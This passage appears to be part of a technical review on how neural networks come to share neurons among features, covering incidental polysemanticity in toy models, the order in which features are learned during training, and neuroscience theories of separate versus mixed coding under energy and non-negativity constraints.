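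If the weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU sets the interference to zero, so neither feature affects the other. Each weight grows to about 1 in size, as it would if its feature had its own neuron, and the neuron comes to respond positively to one feature and negatively to the other. This is a benign collision in the report's terms because it doesn't harm the output, but it does make the neuron harder to interpret. The first version of Jermyn and colleagues' score would miss it.

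### Counting the polysemantic neurons

By symmetry, the neuron with the largest weight for feature i is also the neuron with the largest weight for feature j with probability 1/m. The two weights have opposite signs half of the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

For n = 256, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons at m = 256 and 4 at m = 4096.

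| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Features on a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 32 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 13% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |

The formula counts pairs of features, which is not obviously the same as the number of polysemantic neurons. When m equals n, several features often have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. At m = n = 256, only about 40 neurons start as the strongest neuron for both a feature with a positive weight and a feature with a negative one. Features that lose malign collisions can make up the difference by moving to other neurons. Each neuron has room for one positive and one negative feature, so there are 2m places. If the n features end up in different places at random, the expected number of full neurons is n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)), or 63.9 for m = n = 256. This is almost the same as the earlier result,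 but it doesn't assume that every feature keeps its first neuron.

The researchers tested the predicted count by training the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted, and they describe the constant 1/4 as fairly accurate. In a reply to a comment, Lecomte says that all the weights in these networks were either 0 or close to 1 or −1. This means the features had lined up completely with the neurons, so the count was not the result of features lying in directions rotated away from them.

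This test supports the theory more strongly than a vague match would, because the theory predicts both the trend and the constant before anyone trains a network. The test does not prove the step from starting weights to final neurons. The strong theoretical results cover only the case without interference, and nobody has calculated how likely a feature's largest weight is to stay the largest when all three forces act together. The report suggests studying a very small λ, for which interference would have its full effect before the penalty had much effect.

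Eliminating polysemantic neurons by widening the network takes far more neurons than features. The expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only when the number of neurons, m, exceeds about n²/4, where n is the number of features. That is 16,384 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000 features. By contrast, in the previous kind of network, where features outnumber dimensions, one neuron per feature is in principle enough to remove the need for sharing. Jermyn and colleagues also found more monosemantic neurons in wider networks, using a different toy model.

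### Noise instead of a penalty

Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity. Adding a random number ξₖ to the activation of each neuron k during training pushes the network toward directions that keep the noise out of its outputs. The noise can replace the penalty only if it affects the neurons' axes differently from other directions.

Only some kinds of noise make features line up with neurons. Independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every neuron can't do this in a network whose middle layer has no activation function. The noise has the same distribution after a rotation, so every rotated version of a solution has the same expected loss.

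The noise that reaches output j is Σₖ Wⱼₖξₖ, where ξₖ is the noise in neuron k. If the direction Wⱼ has length 1, the variance of this sum equals the variance of the noise in one neuron, however the weights are spread, but the shape of its distribution depends on the weights. If the noise in each neuron has an excess kurtosis of κ, meaning its kurtosis minus the 3 of a normal distribution, the sum has an excess kurtosis of κ Σₖ Wⱼₖ⁴. The factor Σₖ Wⱼₖ⁴ is 1 when all the weight is on one neuron and 1/m when it is spread evenly over m neurons. The noise therefore keeps its original shape when the weight is concentrated on one neuron and becomes nearly Gaussian when it is spread over many.

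The shape of the noise distribution matters because the ReLU at the output blocks noise that is too small to raise the output above zero. For example, the noise in each neuron might be either 0.1 or −0.1, and the feature that is present might overlap with feature j by −0.15. If feature j is on a single neuron, the noise can never raise its output above zero. If feature j is spread evenly over many neurons, the noise is close to Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it exceeds 0.15 in about 7 per cent of cases. Two-valued noise, which has the lowest possible kurtosis, therefore favours putting a feature on one neuron. Heavy-tailed noise favours spreading it out, because spreading averages away the rare large values.

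This holds only for negative overlaps. At zero overlap, any symmetric noise of the same variance causes the same expected error, and for positive overlaps the effect reverses. So negative excess kurtosis explains how noise can single out the neurons' axes, but the calculation alone doesn't show that training ends with one neuron per feature. Where it does, features collide for the same reason as before. The random starting weights put some features on the same neuron, and the output ReLU lets two features with opposite signs stay there.

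If the middle layer has a ReLU, noise added before the ReLU has no effect on a neuron whose input is far below zero, so even Gaussian noise favours keeping most neurons silent. This distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, but the layer can't represent a feature with a negative activation.

### Features that never occur together

In the main objection raised under the online report, a commenter pointed out that no two features ever occur together in the training data, so an opposed pair does not increase the loss. The commenter proposed switching on each feature independently with some probability, as Elhage and colleagues do. They predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, and would fall to zero with high enough probabilities and long enough training.

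Lecomte agreed that the result depends on this assumption but said it was fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time, and agreed that somebody should measure the effect. The commenter found this plausible but still wished the model had a setting for how often features occur together.

A single opposed pair of features gives part of the answer. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when present. If both are present, their activations cancel, and the network returns 0 for each instead of 1, which gives a squared error of 2. Sharing a neuron therefore adds 2p² to the expected error compared with using separate neurons. Because the cancelled activations incur no penalty, sharing also lowers the expected penalty, but only by 2λp².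 The commenter is therefore right on this point, since for any λ below 1, separate neurons have the lower loss if the features sometimes occur together.

Training may still not separate the two features, because gradient descent has to turn one of their directions gradually towards an empty neuron. If both lengths stay at 1 and one direction turns by a small angle φ, in radians, that feature spreads over two neurons. This raises the expected penalty by about λpφ and lowers the expected squared error by about 2p²φ². For small angles the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the pair is at a local minimum and gradient descent reverses small disturbances.

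The loss falls below its starting value only once φ exceeds about λ/(2p). With λ = 0.01 and p = 0.1, this threshold is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. With p = 0.001, the small-angle formula no longer applies, and the exact loss stays above its starting value until the direction has turned by more than 70 degrees. Common features could separate after a slight disturbance, while rare features would probably stay together. Each side's prediction therefore fits a different range of frequencies. The calculation starts from a pair that has already formed and ignores all other features, so it doesn't show how often pairs would form.

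Ivanov and colleagues describe incidental polysemanticity as a stable attractor that isn't necessary for good performance. In the original data, where separating the features has no benefit, the penalty alone makes the polysemanticity stable.

Frequent co-occurrence doesn't reduce polysemanticity in every model. Jermyn and colleagues' networks became more polysemantic as features became more frequent, although those networks perform a different task. For sparse autoencoders, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives that latents become polysemantic when two features are likely to be present together, whether or not the features are correlated. Neither result tests the commenter's prediction, which is about a different arrangement, opposed pairs on otherwise unneeded neurons.

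The same commenter asked why the model needs a penalty. Without it, benign collisions would not increase the loss, so the commenter expected every neuron to become highly polysemantic. Lecomte answered that every neuron would have nonzero weights for all the features, but that this would mean little because the network has no privileged basis without the penalty. The best solutions only need the features' directions to be at least 90 degrees apart, and Lecomte thought it unclear whether to call these solutions polysemantic. The commenter accepted this explanation.

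In the model, the activation penalty gives the neurons a special status and concentrates each feature on one of them. The penalty can produce polysemantic neurons even though it makes activations sparser, because nothing prevents two features from activating the same neuron.

### From the toy model to trained networks

All the experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* use this toy model, and two of its choices limit how far the result generalises. Penalties on activations are uncommon in practice and are not the main reason modern networks have a privileged basis. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes looking for a similar winner-take-all dynamic caused by activation functions or by layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations. Another commenter suggested demonstrating the effect in a network with a nonlinear hidden layer and more neurons than features.

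The way two features share a neuron is also a special case, because it depends on a negative activation, which a neuron with a ReLU can't have. In InceptionV1, which uses ReLUs, the neuron for cats and cars responds positively to both, so a different mechanism would have to make its two meanings harmless to the network. One candidate in the report is that the two features never occur in the same context, so later layers could use the rest of the input to tell which is present. The authors sketch a toy model of this case in a working note, but the count of n²/(4m) depends on the signs of the weights and might not apply to it.

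Lecomte and colleagues end the workshop paper by calling for research on how much performance a trained network would lose if its neurons were less polysemantic. If two networks performed equally well and only one had mostly monosemantic neurons, the polysemanticity of the other would be avoidable. This would not show that a collision at initialisation caused it, since training can produce the same neurons in other ways.

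In the toy model, one can recognise the effect from the finished weights alone. A network with 256 features and 256 neurons that has 64 opposed pairs must also have 64 empty neurons, which shows that the pairs were unnecessary. But in a real network, the number of features is unknown and few neurons may be completely unused. The report leaves open whether one can distinguish incidental from necessary polysemanticity without training records, and which is more common in practice.

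The paper proposes a way to remove incidental polysemanticity. One duplicates a polysemantic neuron, halves the outgoing weights so that the network's output stays the same, adds a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and continues training. Ideally, each copy then keeps one of the two features. In the toy model, this should work about half of the time. Opposed features exert no force on each other, so the noise determines which copy each one settles on, and both settle on the same copy with probability 1/2. Repeating the procedure on the neurons that remain polysemantic would separate more of them. The paper presents the method only as a possible solution and reports no test of it.

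## The order in which features are learned

A toy network doesn't learn all its features at the same time. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the loss of their compressing networks often stays level and then drops suddenly. The drops coincide with changes in the geometry of the feature directions, and these changes can alter which features share a dimension.

### Plateaus and polygons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works out where the plateaus are for a network with six features and two dimensions. Every input contains exactly one feature, with a random value between 0 and 1. All six features are equally common and important.

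A plateau appears when the weights come close to a critical point, where the slope of the loss is zero. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, so it slows down there even if other weights would give a much lower loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues proved that regular polygons are critical points of this network. Four, five or six features point to the corners of the polygon, and the directions of any others have length zero. In the square, the directions have length 1 and the biases are 0. In the hexagon, where neighbouring directions overlap, the lengths are 1.32 and the biases are −0.62.

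If a feature has no direction, a positive bias settles at the feature's average of 1/12, since the feature is present in a sixth of the inputs with an average value of 1/2. If the bias is negative, the ReLU keeps the output at 0. A corner of the square can also have a bias so negative that its output stays at 0. At each plateau, the six features can therefore be sorted into those that the network recovers, those that it guesses and those that it ignores. A typical run passed through the first three rows of this table, whose losses follow from the paper's formula.

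| Arrangement | Recovered | Guessed | Ignored | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one inactive corner | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 |
| Square | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |

Chen, Lau and colleagues list eight transitions between plateaus. In seven of them, the network starts to recover a feature it had been guessing, while the number of ignored features stays the same. Ignored features probably stay ignored because an output stuck at 0 passes no gradient back through the ReLU, so the loss does not raise its bias again. In the eighth, a pentagon's ignored feature becomes a guessed one, so such an output can occasionally become active again.

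Learning a new feature can take capacity away from an old one. On the first plateau in the table, two of the recovered features point in opposite directions and the third has a dimension to itself. Once the network recovers a fourth feature, all four have a capacity of 1/2. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 2/5.

The researchers started these runs close to a square, with a little noise, so that they would pass through high-loss arrangements. Even so, they show only seven runs with a transition from a batch of 30. They also trained 400 networks from more varied starting weights and found plateaus at the same losses. They drew these weights from a distribution that favours weights fitting 100 examples, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary random start leads through the same sequence.

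### From simpler to more complex arrangements

The drops in loss also follow a pattern in the complexity of the arrangements. Chen, Lau and colleagues measure complexity with the local learning coefficient. For the pentagon and the hexagon, this coefficient is half the number of independent directions in weight space in which the loss changes.

The network has 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). Rotating all the feature directions together never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 directions in parameter space that do change it, and a coefficient of half that number, 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's bias and two weights can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the feature's output stays at 0. That leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7. An arrangement is simple in this sense if many different settings of the weights produce it.

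In the training runs, the estimated coefficient rose at each drop in the loss. A similar preference for simple arrangements early on appears in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits n examples. For large n, the most probable arrangement is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n + c

where L is its loss, λ its local learning coefficient and c a constant that depends partly on which weights were probable beforehand. With few examples, a low λ can outweigh a high loss. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second and the loss becomes decisive. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers L by 0.02055 but raises λ by 1.5 and c by about 2.75, so the hexagon should become more probable at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, the switch occurred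 between 600 and 700.

Gradient descent never made this switch in their experiments with 1,000 training examples, even though the hexagon had the lower loss and was the more probable arrangement. Chen, Lau and colleagues suggest that the switch may have a low probability at each step. A stuck output for the sixth feature would also explain why it never happened.

They propose that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, though not the reverse. Their calculations support this for six of the eight transitions and are inconclusive for the other two, whose Bayesian counterparts would occur at such small n that the formula is unreliable.

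### Learning one after another or all together

In the polygon experiments, every feature was equally common. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies 1,024 features with very different frequencies. Feature i is present with probability proportional to i^−a, so a larger a makes later features rarer. The desired output for a feature is its value multiplied by i^−b, so a larger b makes later features less important.

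In the network without a bottleneck, one trainable matrix turns the input into the output. Its entries start near zero. Feature i depends on a single diagonal entry sᵢ, which changes at the rate

dsᵢ/dt = ηλᵢ(i^−b − sᵢ)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ, proportional to i^−a, is the average of the feature's square. The solution is

sᵢ(t) = i^−b (1 − e^(−ηλᵢt))

A feature that is half as common therefore takes twice as long to learn. The time needed for feature i grows as i^a, so by time t the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features. Nearly all the loss comes from the rest, each of which contributes an amount proportional to i^−(a+2b). Adding up these contributions from feature t^(1/a) onwards gives

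L(t) ∝ t^−α, with α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

This holds if a + 2b is greater than 1, and only in the middle of training, when the network has learned many features but has many more to learn. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09, so training has to run about 2,000 times as long to halve the loss.

The network with a bottleneck compresses the features into K dimensions with a matrix W, applies a trainable matrix B and expands the result again:

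y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + c)

The bias c is also trainable. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that α was about 1 in the middle of training for K = 128, 256 and 512, whatever the values of a and b. Halving the loss then takes only about twice the training time.

The losses of individual features show why the two networks differ. Without a bottleneck, the network had learned about 400 features by time 1,000 and had barely begun to learn the others. With a bottleneck, the errors on all the features fell together. Each entry of B affects many features, so the network can't adjust to the common ones without also changing its output for the rare ones. A simplified calculation without the ReLU or the bias predicts that features are learned at similar rates, but it doesn't predict the exponent of 1, which is an experimental result that Chen, Chen and colleagues have not derived.

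They describe the change from 0.09 to 1 as an acceleration of more than tenfold, but this exaggerates the difference because the figure of 0.09 assumes an unlimited number of features. Summing the exact formula over 1,024 features gives an average exponent of about 0.35 for the period when the number of learned features rises from about 10 to about 100. The network without a bottleneck also has no ReLU or bias, so the bottleneck isn't the only difference. Any advantage is also temporary, since the compressed network eventually stops improving while the other can reach zero loss.

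The main limitation in explaining the origin of superposition is that W is random and stays fixed. The features share dimensions before training, and training can't rearrange them. The experiment therefore shows how superposition affects learning, but doesn't show how a network learns to use superposition. In a follow-up, the researchers trained W as well and found exponents between 0.99 and 1.08, with a slightly lower loss. They still started from a random W and didn't track how the feature directions changed.

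The polygon network also has a bottleneck, but it learned features one at a time, possibly because it started close to a critical point. Scale could also explain the difference. A single new feature is easy to see when there are only six, while hundreds of small transitions could add up to a smooth curve.

### Arrangements that use all the capacity

Ivanov and colleagues examined what happens once the features fill the available dimensions. They trained 3,200 networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The features' capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions, with a small shortfall when features were very sparse.

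To describe how such arrangements change, they use the matrix M = WᵀW, which contains the overlaps between all pairs of features. If gradient descent takes very small steps, M changes at the rate

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

where Φ describes how the loss responds to a change in each overlap. When the features use all the capacity, each eigenspace of M corresponds to a group of features that doesn't interfere with the others. The parts of Φ within an eigenspace lengthen or shorten the directions in that group. The parts that connect two eigenspaces rotate them, which would mix the groups. If MΦ equals ΦM, the connecting parts are zero and the groups stay separate.

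Symmetry can make the two products equal. In a regular pentagon of equally common and equally important features, moving every feature to the next corner leaves all the overlaps, and therefore Φ, unchanged. The two matrices then each have one value on the diagonal, one for neighbouring corners and one for the remaining pairs. Any two matrices with this pattern give the same product in either order.

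This argument shows that the groups don't change while the symmetry is exact. Ivanov and colleagues present it as a proof that such arrangements are stable, but it doesn't show that the network returns to the arrangement after a small disturbance, which they call a hypothesis in the main text of their paper. The polygon experiments show that using all the capacity doesn't always make an arrangement stable. The square has four features with a capacity of 1/2 each, which fills both dimensions, yet some networks changed from the square to the pentagon.

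### Why shared neurons can learn faster

The networks in the polygon experiments had too few dimensions for their features. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when a network has plenty of neurons, they can come to serve several purposes, because sharing them can speed up learning.

They treat each ReLU neuron as a linear neuron with a switch that is on when the neuron's input is positive. Neurons that are on for the same inputs form a pathway. In a pathway with one hidden layer and small, balanced starting weights, the strength u with which it represents a pattern changes according to

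τ du/dt = 2u(s − qu)

Here s measures how strongly the pathway's inputs correlate with the desired outputs, q is the average square of its inputs along the pattern, and τ sets the time scale. Both s and q are averages over the whole dataset, and inputs count as zero when the pathway is off.

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so a modest difference in s soon produces a large difference in strength. If one pathway has twice the s of another, it grows 1,000-fold in the time the other grows 32-fold. By then the faster pathway has removed much of the error that the slower one could have learned from. Jarvis and colleagues describe this as a race between pathways.

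A task with four inputs shows what determines which pathway wins. The first two coordinates of each input are 1 or −1, and the desired output is 1 or −1 depending on whether those coordinates have the same sign. The third coordinate is Δ for the two positive examples and −Δ for the two negative ones. A pathway can respond to both positive examples or to only one.

For the shared pathway, the first two coordinates cancel across the two examples, which leaves a correlation of s = Δ/2. For a pathway with one example, nothing cancels and s = √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two correlations are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Jarvis and colleagues found that ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons changed from one solution to the other at about this point. Shared pathways learned faster above it, where the examples have more in common, and separate pathways learned faster below it.

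In their main task, the network receives the identity of an object and one of three contexts, and has to return the object's properties. Some properties are the same in all contexts and others apply in only one. The trained ReLU network behaved like a network with four pathways. One was on in every context, each of the other three was on in two contexts, and no neuron was specific to one context.

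These pathways can still produce a property that applies in only one context. Suppose an output should be 1 in the first context and 0 in the other two, and the common pathway contributes 1/3 everywhere. The two other pathways that are on in the first context can each add 1/3, and the pathway that is on in the second and third can contribute −2/3. The total is then 1 in the first context and 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0 in each of the others.

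A network with a separate pathway for each context could also solve the task, but in simulations it learned more slowly and its loss curve didn't match the ReLU network's. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the arrangement they found is the fastest available to a network with a single hidden layer. They rule out most alternatives by proof and the last one by simulation.

Sharing increased with the number of contexts. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was on in all but one of them. Sharing also persisted with a second hidden layer, although training then varied from run to run and didn't always find the best features.

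Whether these neurons are polysemantic depends on which properties count as features. A neuron that is on in the first two contexts can be described as responding to two contexts, or to the single property "not the third context". Jarvis and colleagues call the result structured mixed selectivity because the neurons reuse structure that the contexts share, whereas an accidental collision can put any two features on the same neuron.

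### Where the accounts agree

Networks learn stronger correlations first in the analyses of both the race between pathways and the network without a bottleneck. In the experiments with two hidden layers, the common pathway formed at around epoch 500 and the context-dependent ones only at around epoch 12,000. Both analyses use the equations of linear networks, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both also assume small starting weights and simple, artificial inputs.

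The race also resembles the winner-take-all process in incidental polysemanticity, but the winner there depends on the random starting weights and an activation penalty. Jarvis and colleagues use no penalty and trace the outcome to the data. If they are right, retraining the network from different small random weights should produce the same kinds of shared neurons, though in different positions.

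Of the four studies, only theirs directly examines how neurons respond. The middle layers in the other three have no privileged basis, so those results concern only how features share dimensions.

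## Predictions from neuroscience about separate and mixed coding

Brains also contain both kinds of neuron. In the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, grid cells respond to an animal's position and object-vector cells respond to its distance and direction from an object. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity instead. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) traces separate coding to two constraints: firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. The argument also applies to artificial networks trained under similar constraints.

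The theory is about variables that always have a value, such as position, whereas most features in the previous sections were usually absent. A layer codes variables separately if each neuron depends on at most one of them.

### Why a mixed neuron needs a higher baseline

Suppose a variable has an average of 0 and ranges from −1 to 1. A neuron whose activation rises in proportion to the variable needs a baseline of 1 to stay at or above zero. If a neuron adds two independent variables, both can be −1 at once, so it needs a baseline of 2.

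In general, a neuron with the weights M₁ and M₂ for two independent variables that range from −a to a needs a baseline of a(|M₁| + |M₂|). Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the average squared activation, which equals the variance plus the square of the baseline:

σ²(M₁² + M₂²) + a²(|M₁| + |M₂|)²

where σ² is the variance of each variable. Two separate neurons with the same weights use

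σ²(M₁² + M₂²) + a²(M₁² + M₂²)

The mixed neuron therefore uses 2a²|M₁M₂| more.

It is fairer to compare a layer of two separate neurons with the same layer rotated by 45 degrees than with one neuron that carries a sum, because the sum doesn't determine both variables. If both variables are uniform between −1 and 1, each separate neuron needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero, and the layer's total mean squared activity is 2/3 + 2, or 2.67. Each rotated neuron needs a baseline of 1.41, which raises the total to 2/3 + 4, or 4.67. If activity could be negative, neither layer would need a baseline and both totals would be 2/3.

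A network could also save energy by shrinking all its activations. The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues assumes that the layer's total variance is fixed, which rules this out. In training, a penalty on the weights has a similar effect, because smaller activations need larger weights to read them out. A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the variables and must reproduce them exactly. If the mixtures preserve right angles and the size of the readout weights is fixed, the lowest-energy representation again codes the variables separately.

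The published version of the second theorem was wrong. A corrected version assumes that activations depend linearly on the variables, and Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample for the nonlinear case. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, where e₁ and e₂ are the two uniform variables. Four neurons compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). In each pair, one neuron represents the positive values and the other the negative ones, so neither needs a baseline. All four neurons mix the two variables, and the layer's activity energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear representation with readout weights of the same size.

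Four neurons that split e₁ and e₂ in the same way, without mixing them, also use 2/3 units of energy. So when neurons can divide a variable at zero, neither arrangement uses less energy than the other. ReLU networks can do this, so the case for separate coding in them depends on experiments.

### Training with the constraints

In one experiment, Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with 188 hidden neurons on rotated mixtures of six independent variables. They penalised negative activations, squared activations and squared weights. With all three penalties, the neurons separated the variables, and removing any one penalty left the neurons mixed.

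Whether a layer separated the variables also depended on its depth. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers trained on cubed inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones separated the variables. The researchers suggest that the early layers have to undo the cubing first, and that the energy argument applies only once activations are roughly linear in the variables.

Penalising absolute values instead of squares, as the model of incidental polysemanticity does, did not separate the six variables. If values can go below zero, this penalty can favour mixing, for example when features often occur together.

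However, for categories, of which exactly one is present at a time, both the absolute-value penalty and the original constraints produced separate neurons. The original constraints did so because categories are easiest to tell apart when their activation patterns are at right angles, and patterns without negative numbers can be at right angles only if they share no active neurons. The original constraints also exclude the opposed pairs of incidental polysemanticity, which need negative activations.

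### Removing one corner

Real variables are seldom fully independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) replaced the independence requirement with a condition about which combinations of values occur. They consider a linear network with more neurons than variables, no negative activations, exact reconstruction, and penalties on squared activations and weights.

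The baseline of a mixed neuron depends on the lowest value that its weighted sum actually reaches. If the two variables are never at their lowest values together, a smaller baseline is enough. For two variables with averages of 0, separate coding is best if

b² + 2w₁w₂c > b₁² + b₂²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. Here b is the smallest possible baseline of the mixed neuron, b₁ and b₂ are those of two separate neurons with weights of the same size, and c is the covariance of the variables. If any pair of weights reverses the inequality, the best representation contains mixed neurons. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in the condition.

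A small dataset shows how one combination of values can change the outcome. Let two variables take the values −1, 0 and 1 in eight equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) twice each, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) once each. Both averages and the covariance are 0. Both variables reach −1, but never together, so their sum never falls below −1. A neuron that adds them therefore needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. Its squared baseline is 1, while two separate neurons would each need a baseline of 1, and their squared baselines would total 2.

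Now add (−1, −1) as a ninth input. After adjusting for the new averages, the condition for separate coding holds for all weights.

| Data | Energy of one mixed neuron | Energy of two separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Eight inputs, without (−1, −1) | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Nine inputs, with (−1, −1) | 4.89 | 3.11 |

The mixed neuron alone still can't represent both variables, so the best network for the eight inputs keeps the separate neurons. It can add a weak mixed neuron and reduce the other two slightly. If a tenth of each variable's squared weight moves to the mixed neuron, the layer's energy falls from 3.5 to 3.4. Reading out the variables then takes slightly larger weights, but the added weight penalty shrinks with the square of the amount moved. For a small enough move, the energy saved therefore exceeds the added penalty, however strong the weight penalty is.

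Neurons can have weights of either sign, so all four corners of the joint range matter. Dorrell and colleagues prove that separate coding is best whenever all four corners occur, even if the variables are strongly correlated. When a corner is missing, mixed coding can be better, but only if it lowers the baseline enough.

Two features that never occur together leave a corner of their joint range empty, but this doesn't necessarily favour a neuron for both. Suppose each feature is 1 in a fraction p of the inputs and otherwise 0. A neuron that is active for either feature uses energy 2p, the same as two separate neurons. The weight penalty then favours separate neurons, because the shared one doesn't help to tell the features apart. Mixing lowers the energy only when p is above 1/4, and it does so through a neuron that is active when neither feature is present. That neuron uses 1 − 2p, which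 is less than the separate neurons use. So in this theory, a neuron for both cats and cars isn't the best choice just because they seldom appear together.

The condition depends only on whether a combination occurs, not how often, because it assumes exact reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues dropped this assumption in a test on a dataset of four corners, one of which had a probability of 1 per cent. The network separated the variables when errors were penalized heavily. When the penalty was smaller, it reconstructed the rare corner poorly and mixed the variables.

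### Tests in networks and recordings

Dorrell and colleagues tested the condition in nonlinear networks with nine-by-nine-pixel images that had one pixel on. A ReLU network with 25 hidden neurons had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within the region ("what"). The hidden neurons separated into two groups when training penalized activations and weights and the data included all combinations of "where" and "what".

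The researchers then removed combinations from the training data. Removing one combination from a corner didn't produce mixing, but removing more from that corner did. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or duplicating them to create a correlation, had much less effect, even when the variables were equally dependent statistically. Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in an autoencoder with three variables and in a network trained on images of objects. Networks trained on the what-and-where task without the constraints had mixed neurons even when all combinations occurred.

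They also tested recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. These networks had to produce two waves of different frequencies. If one frequency was a multiple of the other, some combinations of the waves' extreme values never occurred, and the neurons mixed the waves. If the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination and the neurons separated them. The neurons also separated the waves for ratios such as 3/2, although the proof for this case is incomplete.

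The evidence from brains comes from two experiments on grid cells, both published in 2019. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid pattern, but the cells still coded only for position. Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern warped towards the rewards, so the cells coded for both position and reward. Position and reward were statistically dependent in both experiments, so independence can't explain the difference. But the animals in Butler and colleagues' experiment also searched for randomly placed rewards, which made every combination of position and reward possible. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, which excluded some combinations.

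Dorrell and colleagues simulated both situations with linear recurrent networks that tracked their own position and their displacement from a reward. They varied the proportion of rooms in which the reward was in one of two fixed places. Separate neurons coded position and displacement until the reward was in one of those two places in every room. This result is more specific than the claim that correlated variables mix, but here the theory explains existing recordings. Dorrell and colleagues say the theory still needs experimental validation.

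Their simulations also show how an experimenter can mistake a separate neuron for a mixed one. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, although every combination of positions was possible. Each neuron coded for one object. When the analysis left out one object, that object's neurons appeared to respond to both of the others, because its position was correlated with theirs. Someone interpreting an artificial network with an incomplete list of features could make the same mistake.

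### Why mixing can be useful

The energy argument assumes that later neurons need the variables themselves. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who studied the prefrontal cortex, proposed that neurons mix variables so that a simple readout can solve many tasks. This readout compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold.

If two variables, s₁ and s₂, are each 0 or 1 and each has its own neuron, a readout that compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activations to a threshold can detect whether both variables are 1, or whether at least one is. But it can't detect whether exactly one is 1, because no weighted sum is above a threshold for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding a third neuron, ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1), makes this possible. The third neuron is active only when both variables are 1, so s₁ + s₂ minus twice its activation is 1 when exactly one variable is 1, and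 0 otherwise.

There are 16 ways to sort the four combinations into two groups. A readout can produce 14 of them from the two separate neurons, and all 16 when the third neuron is added. The third neuron helps because it mixes the variables nonlinearly. Rotating the two original neurons also mixes the variables, but it adds no new groupings because any weighted sum of the rotated activations is also a weighted sum of the original ones. A review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, notes that linear mixing doesn't guarantee the advantages of nonlinear mixing and is rare in recordings.

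Besides the proposed benefit of flexible readout, mixed codes may represent information more reliably. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that this holds whatever the task and without assuming a linear readout. If so, mixed neurons should be common even where no task requires a combination of variables. Dorrell and colleagues offer another explanation, that saving energy can favour mixing when some combinations of values are missing. Finding a mixed neuron therefore doesn't show that the network needs it for a complicated decision.

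Whittington and colleagues suggest that the best code depends on what the network has to generalise to. A brain that has practised a few kinds of trial many times can treat each kind as its own case and use neurons for particular combinations of variables. Separate coding may be better when the brain has to handle new combinations of familiar variables.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that training feedforward networks on many tasks produces what they call abstract representations, rather than a mixture of everything. These representations allow learning from a few examples and reliable generalisation to new tasks. Johnston and Fusi equate them with what machine-learning researchers call disentangled representations, but define them by the geometry of the whole layer. A layer can have this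 geometry even if its neurons are polysemantic, as they are in rotated layers.

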